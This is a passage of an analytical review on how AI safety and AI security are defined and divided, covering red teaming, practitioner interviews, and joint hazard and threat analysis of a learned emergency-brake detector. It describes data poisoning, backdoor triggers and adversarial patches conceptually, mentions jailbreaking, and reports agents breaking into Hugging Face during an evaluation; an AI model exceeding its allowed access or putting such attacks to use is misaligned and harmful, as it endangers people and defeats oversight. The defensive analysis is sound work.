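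Khlaaf also says that alignment should not count as part of safety at all, which is harder to accept. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* lists alignment among the main areas of AI safety research, with good reason. If developers fear that a system will pursue a goal nobody gave it, failure to meet the requirement is itself the hazard. Khlaaf's own account of safety includes harm from failed attempts to meet the intent. Alignment work can therefore remove some hazards, but it can't show that the developers have found the others.

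### Why a threat score does not measure harm

Companies have long offered bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security weaknesses. Some researchers proposed doing the same for harmful behaviour in AI systems and ranking the reports with a security scoring method such as Microsoft's DREAD. DREAD rates a weakness by its potential damage, how many users it affects, and how easily someone could discover, reproduce and exploit it.

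Khlaaf objects that such scores are subjective, and that they rank vulnerabilities rather than the harm a system may do to people around it. Suppose the emergency brake's detector misses people in dark coats. There is no attacker, so it makes no sense to ask how easily one could exploit the flaw. If the flaw is also hard to notice, its low discoverability rating pulls the total down, although a car can hit someone in a dark coat whether or not anybody knows about the flaw.

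Khlaaf would rather start from hazards and rate each one by severity and likelihood. One of the paper's example hazards is a language model writing biased text that harms some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates its severity as "critical", because it may injure several people, and its likelihood as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Threat modelling is still part of this larger assessment, since an attack can lead to a hazard.

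The assessment also needs an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Engineers of automated vehicles already write these descriptions. SMIRK's would include a rural road and clear daylight. Khlaaf proposes them for AI systems in general. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and don't certify a "generic" vehicle. A company that sells one language model for law, medicine and journalism would have to assess each use separately.

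This is a sensible way to organise the work, but the paper leaves the hardest part, estimating likelihood, to others. Khlaaf acknowledges that nobody has a good way to work out how likely a learned component is to fail, because its designers determine how it learns but not what it learns. Until someone solves that problem, a hazard rating for a language model may be nearly as subjective as a DREAD score, though it at least rates the right thing.

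### What "red teaming" means now

Red teaming began in military war games and moved into cybersecurity. A red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to find weaknesses and to see whether the defenders notice and respond. In AI, the term has come to mean giving a model prompts that might draw out harmful answers, and later retraining the model to avoid such answers. Khlaaf points out that this explores harms the model might cause rather than testing anyone's ability to fight off an attack, so a better name would be boundary testing or stress testing.

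A security red team testing the emergency brake might try to get altered weights through the update channel and see how long the manufacturer took to notice. An AI red team might show the detector thousands of strange images and count the misses. A manager who reads that "the red team found nothing serious" can't tell which test the team ran.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Khlaaf, but official and commercial documents soon used "red teaming" more broadly than Khlaaf did. An American executive order of October 2023 defined it as organised testing to find an AI system's "flaws and vulnerabilities", and gave harmful or discriminatory outputs as examples. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes this definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the broad sense remained in use. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming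 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes AI red teaming as a practice for identifying "safety and security risks".

The broad sense causes problems, even if usage decides what words mean. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines whether the share of attacks that succeed against a model can measure how safe the model is. The paper finds the term "AI red teaming" so loose that it bases its detailed argument on a narrower activity, jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

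Practitioners also describe red teaming in different ways. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with people who red-team generative AI. One participant described simulating hostile hackers to find flaws in networks and systems, which is close to the older meaning. Another compared red teams to security guards who keep harmful information away from the AI. A third received a list of keywords to work through and had no broader goal to discuss with colleagues.

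*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) concludes that red teams tend to cover risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) is harsher, arguing that because each developer can choose which threats to test for, red teaming can become "security theater" that a company points to whenever people express concern.

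*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) agrees with Khlaaf that AI red teaming has become disconnected from cybersecurity. Khlaaf would rename the testing of models, but this paper would keep the name and extend the work to hardware, software, networks, data and people. For the brake, that would mean attacking the update channel and the labelling process as well as showing the detector odd images. This proposal is probably more practical, because people would be doing more under a name they already use. The team would still have to report which parts it had attacked.

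### Two attempts to separate AI safety from AI security

Qi and colleagues wanted to keep people who manage AI risk from accidentally leaving out either safety or security. They use the direction criterion to describe what each field protects, and treat the presence of an adversary as a separate question. People who work on security nearly always assume an adversary, and people who work on safety increasingly do too.

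*AI Safety vs. AI Security* distinguishes safety from security by intent alone, and illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation and checks whether the numbers match. This safety tool fails against Eve, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum. For security, Alice therefore uses a message authentication code, which is similar, but calculating it also requires a secret key. Eve doesn't have the key, so she can't produce a matching code.

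The illustration is clear, but it makes the fields look more separate than they are. The security tool, an authentication code, detects noise as well as tampering. Neither tool would detect a mistake Alice made when she wrote the message, and that kind of error is the main worry with a badly trained detector.

The two papers differ more in their definitions than in how they classify cases. If someone hijacks a self-driving car and crashes it, Qi and colleagues would call the hijacking a security failure and the crash a safety matter. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* gives the same example and classifies it the same way. Yet it defines AI safety as avoiding "unintended" harm, and a hijacker may well intend the crash. The paper sets out to distinguish safety from security by intent, but in this example it relies on the direction of the harm (to the car or from it).

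Distinguishing harm to a system from harm by it helps with an argument about jailbreaks. Critics say there is little to worry about when somebody tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, because the instructions are usually naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard is a property of the system that its developers meant to protect, so breaking it defeats the system's security, however useless the answer is. How much harm the answer could do is then a question of safety. The distinction is useful because the next model may give better instructions while the safeguard keeps the same weakness.

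A third paper shows that people can agree on definitions and still misunderstand each other. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), from the software company Red Hat, gives definitions similar to those of Qi and colleagues, but it calls security vulnerabilities "static" and safety hazards "dynamic". Qi and colleagues say almost the reverse, that safety risks stay fairly stable once identified and security risks keep changing.

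Both descriptions are reasonable. Sidhpurwala and colleagues are thinking of a flaw that exists from the day a programmer writes it, and of offensive text, which society may judge differently in ten years. Qi and colleagues are thinking of attackers who invent new methods, and of accidents that recur at a steady rate. A manager who read only one paper could easily give the ongoing budget to the wrong team.

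*AI Safety vs. AI Security* lists hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders among the possible adversaries, all of them human. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Hugging Face suffered an attack, but for OpenAI the event looks more like an accident, because the intruder was its own system. The intent criterion can't be used to classify the event until somebody decides whether an agent's aims count as intent.

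Gekker and colleagues put this kind of event under security. One of their priorities is to model the threat from AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on. Others would call the same work AI safety or "control". The agenda lists "control" as another ambiguous word, which can mean the general problem of steering AI systems or a specific set of safeguards for very advanced ones. "Alignment" can likewise mean matching the wishes of one user or the values of society.

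The agenda therefore recommends a standard taxonomy. The recommendation came from interviews and a workshop where 14 experts scored possible priorities. Seven more experts then judged how hard each would be to carry out. Clearer language ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance, so the experts seem to have thought it easy and worthwhile but not urgent. Some of the agenda's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but a standard taxonomy would add little to what those companies can sell.

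Gekker and colleagues suggest a glossary that records competing definitions, surveys of how people use the terms, and tests of whether new definitions improve understanding. They don't want a committee to impose a single meaning on each word. They also warn that some disputes about words are really disputes about goals, which a glossary can't resolve.

### Funding rules and the names of institutes

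When a funder writes these definitions into its rules, they affect what researchers can propose. The US National Science Foundation's programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had a separate programme for defences against attacks on AI. Qi and colleagues cite both programmes as examples of a boundary between the fields. A researcher who wanted to study how the brake's detector copes with both dirt and painted stripes would have had to split the proposal or drop one of the two problems.

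The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency, NIST, also lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It refers developers to practice in fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and to NIST's own cybersecurity framework for security, so developers who follow both references will learn two vocabularies.

Qi and colleagues worry that people who draw such distinctions and people who use "AI safety" more broadly may misunderstand each other. For example, academics might campaign for AI safety rules and assume that these will cover attacks, while officials who are used to separating the fields write rules that deal only with accidents. Each side would then think that it had agreed with the other, even though the rules left out attacks.

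Governments have since changed their own wording. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

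"Security" in the British name mostly means protecting the public and the state. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon, the institute treats this as a security matter, although nobody has attacked the chatbot. By the direction criterion it would be a safety matter, because the harm goes from the system to the outside world. Qi and colleagues had noted in 2024 that the institute's definitions of the two terms fitted that criterion. The institute was already testing models for dangerous uses of this kind under its old name, so the renaming mostly changed what that work was called.

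### Who was responsible for attacks on models?

Several researchers have interviewed people who build machine-learning systems about security. Most of these studies are several years old and describe companies before AI agents were common. The earliest, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), drew on interviews with 28 organisations and found that they lacked the tools to protect their models, detect attacks on them or respond.

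For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees and asked them to draw their systems and mark where an attacker might strike. The participants knew a good deal about machine learning but were familiar with few of the attacks on it.

In ordinary security, a "backdoor" is a hidden way into a system. In machine learning, it usually means a pattern that an attacker has taught the model, through its training data, to respond to in a chosen way. One participant, asked about the machine learning kind, thought instead of a malicious piece of Python code. An attacker could use doctored images to teach the emergency brake's detector to ignore anybody carrying a certain umbrella. An engineer who searched the program for a backdoor would find nothing, because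 the attacker would not have changed the code.

Other participants switched from attacks on models to ordinary break-ins mid-sentence. One began with how somebody might fool the model with an altered input and ended up talking about access keys. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned a defence, and all 13 named a conventional one, such as passwords or encryption. Only eight mentioned anything that would make an attack on the model itself harder. Several had such a measure in place, for example a person who checked the data, but did not regard it as security.

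Four of the 15 participants thought that defending models against attacks was someone else's responsibility. One called it a "concern of the other teams", and another thought that the client was the weak point. About half doubted that anyone would have a reason to attack. This was not unreasonable for some of their products, but one participant described criminals already exploiting gaps in AI systems to commit fraud.

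In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked why companies left models undefended. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through a freelancing website. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none reported monitoring one for attacks afterwards. Companies had not made clear whose job it was to defend the model. Machine-learning teams rarely communicated with security teams, or with other machine-learning teams working on different parts of the same system. Several participants believed machine learning and security were completely separate fields.

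These participants closely resemble the Japanese suppliers, but they mostly worked on products such as sales forecasts and shopping recommendations. Someone who builds brakes may be more careful, because their mistakes are more likely to injure people. Bieringer and colleagues also approached two large multinationals, but both refused after assessing the risk, so the study describes only small companies.

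More recent work has added less than one might hope. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says that practitioners' awareness is still generally low and partly blames universities, but it relies on earlier studies for this. It also observes that researchers mostly study altered inputs, while practitioners worry more about poisoned training data and stolen models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) uses interviews with industry professionals to examine whether their concern depends on a background in security, machine learning or privacy. It cites an earlier study of 72 participants, which concluded that companies put functionality first and gave security little attention. The interviews that directly address who is responsible for defending a model date from 2023 or earlier, and companies may have reorganised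 since.

### Hazard analysis in machine-learning companies

Safety engineering was at least as unfamiliar. Between June and August 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports that the participants had no shared definition of risk. Some meant harm to users or society, others meant a breach of the company's published AI principles, and a few meant a violation of human rights. A product manager said that sociologists started from harm, whereas engineers often thought in terms of failure. A safety engineer would want both words, because some failures are harmless and a system can also hurt people when nothing has failed.

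The researchers then introduced two methods from safety engineering, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In FMEA, which some of the Japanese safety engineers also used, the analyst lists a system's functions and the ways each could fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiplies the three scores. In STPA, which Leveson developed, the analyst starts from the losses that people want to avoid, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and looks for commands that would be unsafe. For the emergency brake, these would include a command to brake that comes too late or when nobody is there.

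Participants liked the structure that both methods offered. Many already knew something similar to FMEA, but parts of STPA were unfamiliar, and they thought somebody would have to translate the terms of both. Khlaaf, however, considers FMEA unsuitable for learned components. Engineers designed it for random hardware failures, whereas learned components fail systematically. So although machine-learning companies would find FMEA easier to adopt, it may suit their products less well than STPA.

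The answers are only first impressions. Each method got about a five-minute introduction, with a car tyre or a surgical technique as the example, and about ten minutes of discussion. Only two of the 30 participants were engineers, and many of the others advised on products they did not build.

They had nevertheless run into questions about who was responsible for what. One product manager could not say whether researchers or product managers should check that test data was representative. Others found problems but had no authority to make anyone fix them. One participant said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new type of person.

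Some of the difficulties came from the technology. FMEA begins with a list of functions, but a research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that a large model has no clear boundaries between its functions, because they are spread across the whole network. An engineer analysing an emergency brake can list "detect pedestrians" as a function. The next step is to divide it into smaller functions, such as detecting children, but nobody can identify the weights that do this.

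## Which dangers go unrecorded when a learned component is analysed?

Engineers can't find the dangers of the emergency brake's detector by inspecting its weights, so they rely on the HARA and the TARA. Both analyses can omit a danger that involves safety and security together, even if each team has done its job well. The two together can therefore be incomplete, although managers naturally assume that they contain everything important.

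### A separate HARA and TARA for the brake

In this example, most of the safety team's work comes from the HARA that SMIRK's developers published. The developers did no TARA, so the security team's work is invented.

The safety team identifies two hazards, a missed pedestrian and ghost braking. Borg and colleagues gave a missed pedestrian very high severity, because the person could easily die, but also high controllability, because the driver can still brake. They gave ghost braking high severity and very low controllability, because the driver cannot counteract it. These ratings strongly affect later work. Under ISO 26262, the most severe events in common driving situations get ASIL B if almost every driver could prevent the harm, and ASIL D if hardly any could.

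The team then writes requirements. The car must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The detector may produce at most one false detection per thousand images. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must miss a pedestrian in at most one. Borg and colleagues also wrote twenty requirements for the images, to make them relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, the images must show crossing pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and every pedestrian must have a correct label.

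The security team lists as assets the weights stored in the car, the keys that protect updates, and the messages between the camera, the radar and the brakes. The threats it lists are altered or stolen weights and forged messages. It rates the feasibility of each attack path on four levels, from very low to high, and combines this rating with the impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe how to rate the feasibility of an attack. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, it gives three example methods. Engineers can score each thing an attacker needs, such as time and equipment, and add up the scores. They can use part of CVSS, a common scoring system for software weaknesses. Or they can consider only whether the attacker needs a network connection, a position nearby, local access or physical access.

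The team rates the impact of altered weights as severe but the feasibility of the attack as low, since an attacker would have to defeat the signature check. It gives the threat a risk value of 3 and strengthens the check. Both teams finish on time, and reviewers approve both documents.

### Dangers that each team leaves to the other

Suppose somebody now sets up the striped board behind a crossing. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), excludes from its scope attacks and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The safety team therefore considers stripes that appear by chance, if it thinks of stripes at all, and leaves painted boards to the security team.

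The security team asks which asset has lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The weights are unaltered, nobody has forged a message, and the camera has sent an accurate picture of a striped board. A team that counts only weights, keys and messages as assets will find no such loss. It may reasonably conclude that a detector confused by stripes is a poor detector, and that poor performance is the safety team's responsibility under ISO 21448.

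The choice of assets could keep such dangers from going unrecorded. Pavlitska and colleagues count the network's behaviour and outputs as assets, so anything that makes the network give a wrong answer compromises one of them. But a security engineer who is used to protecting files and signals may not think of behaviour as something that can lose its integrity.

Researchers divide the subject in a similar way. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that research on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network fail, usually belongs to cybersecurity. It argues that people working on ISO 21448 can't overlook them, because malicious signs and obstacles are part of a self-driving car's operating environment.

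Learned components make the problem harder to avoid. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) observes that safety and security are more closely linked for AI, because AI systems are exposed to their surroundings and process every input they receive. For example, an attacker who can't get into a car's network can still put an object in front of its camera.

A danger can also be missed between two safety analyses, even when security is not involved. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a perception module that needs only ordinary quality management under ISO 26262. The module may still fail to identify objects in certain conditions without any hardware fault, and that kind of failure falls under ISO 21448. An engineer who took "quality management only" to mean "harmless" would miss the danger.

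### Training images that appear on neither list

The twenty requirements for SMIRK's images concern their quality. None concerns who is allowed to change them, which made sense for a simulator project.

The production car in the running example learns from images collected on the road. Its security team analyses the car, and the servers that hold the images are outside the scope of ISO/SAE 21434. The machine-learning team looks after the images but took part in neither the safety analysis nor the security analysis. As a result, the safety team has recorded what the images should show and the security team has recorded how to protect the finished weights, but nobody has noted that a contractor could change the image labels.

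Suppose the contractor removes the labels from a few hundred pictures of people with a certain kind of umbrella. This breaks the requirement that every pedestrian be labelled correctly, but a check on a small sample would probably miss it. Testing may miss it too, because if the contractor changes the labels before the machine-learning team sets some images aside for testing, the test images contain the same errors. The test then counts the detector as correct when it ignores people with these umbrellas.

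A security team can avoid this gap if it starts from a framework made for learned components. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) maps the assets and weaknesses of a vehicle's vision system to three points of attack: the data, the model and the input. The umbrella pictures belong under data and the striped board under input, so a team using this framework would have a place to record both.

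### One weakness with two names and two low ratings

The safety and security teams may also record the same weakness separately without realising that it is the same. Suppose a safety tester notices that the detector is worse at detecting people with strong stripes behind them. The safety team records this as "reduced detection against high-contrast backgrounds". Such backgrounds are rare, so the team gives the weakness a low exposure rating and therefore a low priority.

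A security engineer reads about adversarial patches, printed patterns that mislead a neural network, and records "adversarial patch attack on camera". If the team rates feasibility only by the type of access an attack requires, attacks that need physical presence usually get the lowest grade, so this entry gets a low priority.

Each team's rating is reasonable given what it knows, but each team lacks a fact that the other has. The safety team thinks the stripes are rare, but the security team knows that somebody could paint them. The security team thinks the attack is difficult, but the safety team has already seen the detector fail on stripes that nobody designed. A manager who reads both lists sees two minor problems with different names, one graded by ASIL and the other from 1 to 5, and has little reason to suspect that they are the same problem.

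### Ratings that depend on where the pedestrian is

A failure rate measured on ordinary roads stops being valid when an attacker chooses the inputs, as the invented figures for the board illustrated. Other parts of the HARA have the same weakness.

A missed pedestrian is rated highly controllable on the assumption that the driver will usually see the person and brake. This is reasonable on a straight rural road in daylight, as in SMIRK's scenarios. But someone could deliberately put the board just after a blind bend, where the driver would see the person too late. The hazard would still be "missed pedestrian", with low controllability, and the safety team would have given it a stricter ASIL.

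The requirement for sequences of five images fails in a similar way. SMIRK's camera takes ten images a second, so if the detector misses somebody in one image, it can try again a tenth of a second later. This protects well against scattered misses, but a striped board stays behind the person in all five images, and the detector may miss the person in all of them.

### Two networks that learned from the same images

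The second network, in SMIRK's safety cage, is an autoencoder. It compresses each camera image into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It rebuilds images fairly well when they are like those it trained on, but does badly on unfamiliar ones. If the rebuilt image differs from the original by more than a threshold, the cage rejects the detection. This is meant to prevent ghost braking.

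Borg and colleagues trained the detector and the autoencoder on the same images, so the two are not fully independent checks, even though they have different designs and do different jobs. Suppose somebody adds many pictures of a traffic cone, labelled as a pedestrian, to the images used to train both components for the production car. The detector learns to classify the cone as a pedestrian. The autoencoder learns to rebuild pictures of the cone, so it no longer treats them as unfamiliar. The hand-written rules would probably not stop the car from braking hard for the cone, because a cone standing on the road is physically possible.

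The probability that both networks fail is:

**P(both fail) = P(detector fails) × P(autoencoder fails, given that the detector has failed)**

Suppose, using invented figures, that the detector mistakes one object in 1,000 for a person, and the autoencoder misses one in 100 of those mistakes. The car then brakes wrongly for one object in 100,000. The safety team could measure both figures correctly on clean images. But for the cone, both probabilities are close to 1, because the same pictures caused both failures.

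The cage also gives no protection against missing a pedestrian. It examines an image only after the detector has found somebody in it, so it can cancel braking but never start it. The statement "two networks check each image" in the safety case would therefore be accurate for ghost braking but not for missed pedestrians.

### Fixes that change the other team's assumptions

SMIRK's cage follows the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly": after it rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images show. This is a sensible way to reduce ghost braking in a simulator where each scene has only one object. On a real road, an attacker who made a pedestrian look strange in a single image, for example with a flash of light, might stop the car from braking for that person at all. The security team would consider such an attack, but nobody has told it about the policy, and the safety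 team, which knows about the policy, has no reason to think about flashes of light.

A security measure can cause the same kind of trouble. Suppose the security team learns about the board and adds a filter that discards any image containing suspicious stripes. Discarding suspicious input is normal practice in security, since a server can usually refuse a strange request without hurting anyone. But for the emergency brake, discarding the image has the same effect as missing the pedestrian, so the person in front of the board is no safer even though the filter has blocked the attack.

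An assumption can also go out of date after both teams have finished. The security team might accept the risk of forged camera messages because the safety cage will reject them. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a team that retains a risk because of an assumption records the reason as a "cybersecurity claim", which somebody can then monitor. This helps only if the safety team knows about the claim. Otherwise that team may raise the cage's threshold a year later to reduce missed pedestrians, without realising that the security team depends on the old value.

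### A joint review of the brake

Standards bodies have known about this type of problem for some time. Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and Jadidbonab (2024) mention PAS 11281, a 2018 British code of practice for managing security risks that could compromise safety in connected vehicles. *SaSeVAL* (2021) describes a cross-check, based on a draft of ISO/SAE 21434, in which safety experts systematically compare the hazardous events in their finished HARA with the damage scenarios in the TARA. Some damage scenarios, such as the theft of weights, have no counterpart in the HARA.

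For the emergency brake, the cross-check would quickly connect altered weights to missed pedestrians. But it only compares existing entries, so it would not find the painted board or the changed labels if neither team had written them down. To find those, the reviewers have to ask how somebody could cause each hazard on purpose, and what each safety measure and test result depends on. The machine-learning team has to take part, because only its members know that both networks were trained on the same images.

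A tool can automate part of a joint review. *From HARA and TARA to Risk-Based Safety and Security Dependency Testing*, by Trentinaglia, Fockel and colleagues, uses an emergency brake with a camera and a radar as its example. The HARA contributes the hazard "no emergency braking", and the TARA contributes the threat "manipulated camera data". Engineers attach each to the part of the system where it occurs and describe the messages between the parts. The tool then works out how faults and attacks spread, and lists the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that would cause the hazard.

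In the example, the tool finds that emergency braking fails to occur when someone tampers with the camera and the radar also fails. A security team would normally list only the tampering, and a safety team only the radar failure. Trentinaglia and colleagues treat the result as an assumption to test, because tampering alone might be enough. In SMIRK's design it would be, since the radar only detects that an object is present and identifying it as a person depends on the camera image. The tool can combine only the hazards and threats it is given, so it cannot include a danger that nobody has recorded. One of the two organisations behind the white paper, dSPACE, makes the simulation software used for the tests, and the paper demonstrates the method on a single example.

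The table shows the results of the separate analyses and of an imagined joint review.

| Danger | Separate HARA | Separate TARA | Joint review | Cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights make cars miss people | Missed pedestrian, with no attacker | Altered weights, with a risk value of 3 | An attack that causes a known hazard in every car | The teams use "hazard" and "threat" for different stages of one event |
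| A striped board behind a crossing | Rare background, low exposure | Patch attack, low feasibility, or nothing | One weakness that anyone with paint can exploit | Different names and scales; each standard's scope |
| The board stands after a blind bend | High controllability | Location not considered | The driver cannot brake in time | The TARA has no rating for controllability |
| Changed labels in the training images | Rules on quality, none on access | Outside the vehicle | The detector and its tests contain the same error | The machine-learning team took part in neither analysis |
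| A cone labelled as a pedestrian | Ghost braking, with the cage as protection | Nothing | Both networks fail together | Safety engineers treated the checks as independent |
| One strange image cancels braking | The policy is listed as a safety measure | Nothing | An attacker can use the policy | The security team never saw the policy |
| Camera tampering during a radar fault | Radar fault only | Tampering only | The combination | Each team considers one type of cause |
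| A filter discards striped images | Nothing | Listed as a security measure | The filter itself causes missed pedestrians | "Reject the input" is safe for a server but not for a brake |

The inventor of an imagined review already knows the dangers it will find, so a real review would probably miss some of them. It would also take time, since one small system with two hazards yielded eight dangers.

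### A published joint analysis of five weaknesses

Pavlitska and colleagues carried out a joint analysis of a class of systems rather than one product. They considered networks that interpret camera images in cars that can drive themselves at least some of the time. For each of five weaknesses, they identified a hazard and one or more threats. They rated the hazards as in a HARA and the threats as in a TARA, then wrote safety goals and decided how to treat the threats.

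The table summarises their main entries.

| Weakness | Hazard | Threat | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The network fails to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions | An unseen object makes the network fail | Medium | High |
| Low efficiency | The car perceives a danger too late to brake or steer | Fast-changing scenes slow the network | Medium | Medium |
| | | Late outputs affect planning | Low | Low |
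| Lack of explainability | Engineers can't find hidden failures | An attacker causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium | Medium |
| Implausible outputs | False obstacles trigger wrong manoeuvres | An attacker inserts an object that makes no sense in the scene | Low | Medium |
| Lack of robustness | Crafted inputs cause misclassification | An attacker places a crafted object in the scene | Medium | High |
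| | | An attacker adds manipulated images to the training data | High | High |
| | | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | Medium | High |

The painted board and the tampered training images both belong under lack of robustness in this table. The analysis also links safety and security for each weakness. For example, a network that is too slow can fail to react in time without any attack, and an attacker can slow it further with flickering lights.

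Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that how much a weakness matters depends on whether one is assessing safety or security. Their clearest example is implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. They consider these fairly unimportant for safety but more serious for security, because an attacker could use nonsensical objects to mislead the car without triggering its usual safety responses. The security risk is still only medium, below that of poor generalisation and lack of robustness, and the attack is hard to carry out unnoticed if somebody monitors the system.

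The low safety rating is questionable. It depends partly on the judgement that a driver may be able to regain control after a false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre, but Borg and colleagues judged almost the opposite about ghost braking, which is one such manoeuvre. The analysis is also inconsistent about whether there is a driver. It gives crafted inputs the worst controllability grade because highly automated cars have no driver to fall back on, but such a car would also have no driver when it detects a floating pedestrian. If the analysis made the same assumption in both cases, implausible outputs might matter about as much for safety as for security.

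Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement and do not come from incident data or a wider group of experts. They also did not first do a separate HARA and TARA, so their study can't show how many dangers the joint work added.

### Categories that slip even in a joint analysis

The analysis also shows how easily safety and security categories are confused. It defines hazards as sources of harm from a safety perspective and threats as sources of harm from a security perspective. Neither definition mentions a malfunction or an attacker, so it is hard to tell whether an entry is a hazard or a threat.

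One hazard in the HARA is misclassification caused by "crafted adversarial inputs". Someone has to craft such an input, so under ISO 26262 the hazard results from an attack, not from malfunctioning behaviour. This matters because each hazard needs an exposure rating. Engineers can estimate how often cars drive in rain, but the frequency of crafted objects depends on who wants to make them.

The reverse happens in the TARA. In an early list of threats, an attacker deliberately puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car. By the time Pavlitska and colleagues rate this threat, they have dropped the attacker and describe it as "Unseen object causes model failure". They give it medium feasibility because it is a "rare input". Rarity is a good reason for a low exposure rating, but it doesn't make an attack difficult, because an attacker can put an unusual object on a road as easily as a common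 one.

A similar change affects late outputs, with worse consequences. The early list includes an attacker who delays messages between the network and the part of the car that plans its movements. In the ratings, this becomes "Output latency affects planning", with low feasibility because it is an "internal issue", and the recommended treatment is to accept and monitor the risk. A manufacturer that followed this advice would accept the risk of an attacker delaying its cars' braking, although nobody had rated how hard that attack would be. According to the HARA, late perception can prevent the car from braking in time and leaves the driver no time to take over.

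Training data also falls between categories. The analysis names the training pipeline as an asset, then sets it aside because the weaknesses of neural networks don't directly affect it. Yet it later lists adding manipulated images to the training data as a threat to the network's behaviour, and rates this as highly feasible. It recommends monitoring the dataset's integrity, so the danger is still recorded. But a company that assigned its security work by asset might leave nobody responsible for the pipeline.

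Lack of explainability is an odd hazard for a different reason. Pavlitska and colleagues describe the inability to debug a network as not directly hazardous, but it makes other hazards harder to find. Still, a HARA has no column for such problems, so recording it as a hazard is probably better than leaving it out.

These mistakes are easy to see in a published table, and companies' internal analyses may well contain more. They suggest putting a HARA and a TARA side by side is not enough if the people filling them in lose track of whether there is an attacker.

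### Requirements that conflict with one another

A joint analysis can also start from the requirements the two teams produce. Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues (2025) do this for car brakes in *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*. They point out that when the HARA and TARA are separate, a security feature may compromise a safety requirement, or a set of requirements may be impossible to satisfy together. They use a simple logical model to classify several kinds of interaction between requirements, including those that appear when a system changes.

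This approach would find different problems from the one Pavlitska and colleagues used. It would catch the filter that discards striped images, because the car must brake for every pedestrian and the filter stops it from detecting some of them. It would miss the changed labels, because no requirement covers who may edit them and so the change conflicts with nothing. Arnaboldi and colleagues present their classification as a set of ideas and suggest that it can help engineers even without formal methods. Their example illustrates the classification but does not test whether engineers who use it find more conflicts.

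*Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey of methods, distinguishes four possible relations between safety and security requirements. One may depend on the other, they may reinforce each other, they may conflict, or they may have no effect on each other. The survey's example of a conflict is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire.

The best evidence of real conflicts concerns timing. Engineers can add a message authentication code to each message sent inside a car to guard against forgery. A longer code is harder to guess but takes up more of the message, and the network connecting the car's control computers has little spare capacity. *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (2020) warns that these codes can make messages miss their deadlines. In design experiments, considering security and timing together greatly increased the chance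 of finding a design that satisfied both. In some cases no such design could be found.

Better hardware can remove a conflict of this sort. *Impact of Vehicular Communications Security on Transportation Safety* (2008) used simulations to study cars that warn one another by radio, including for emergency braking. The security methods of the time pushed the cars' processors to their limits or beyond, but with enough processing power, emergency braking was almost as safe as with no security at all. Those processors are long out of date, but a team that finds a similar conflict today may still need faster hardware more than a compromise between safety and security.

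### Which of these gaps has anyone observed?

No published experiment appears to have given the same learned component to separate safety and security teams and to a joint team, then counted the dangers that each recorded. The design experiments on message timing come closest, because they compare designs made with and without considering safety and security together. But they test ways of searching for a design, not teams of people, and they don't involve a neural network.

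Proposals for joint methods are much more common than comparisons. *SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) combines the HARA with the STRIDE checklist. It classifies threats by probability to determine how many countermeasures to consider, and it quantifies how much a successful attack would contribute to safety problems. It predates most work on learned components in cars and doesn't address tampered training images.

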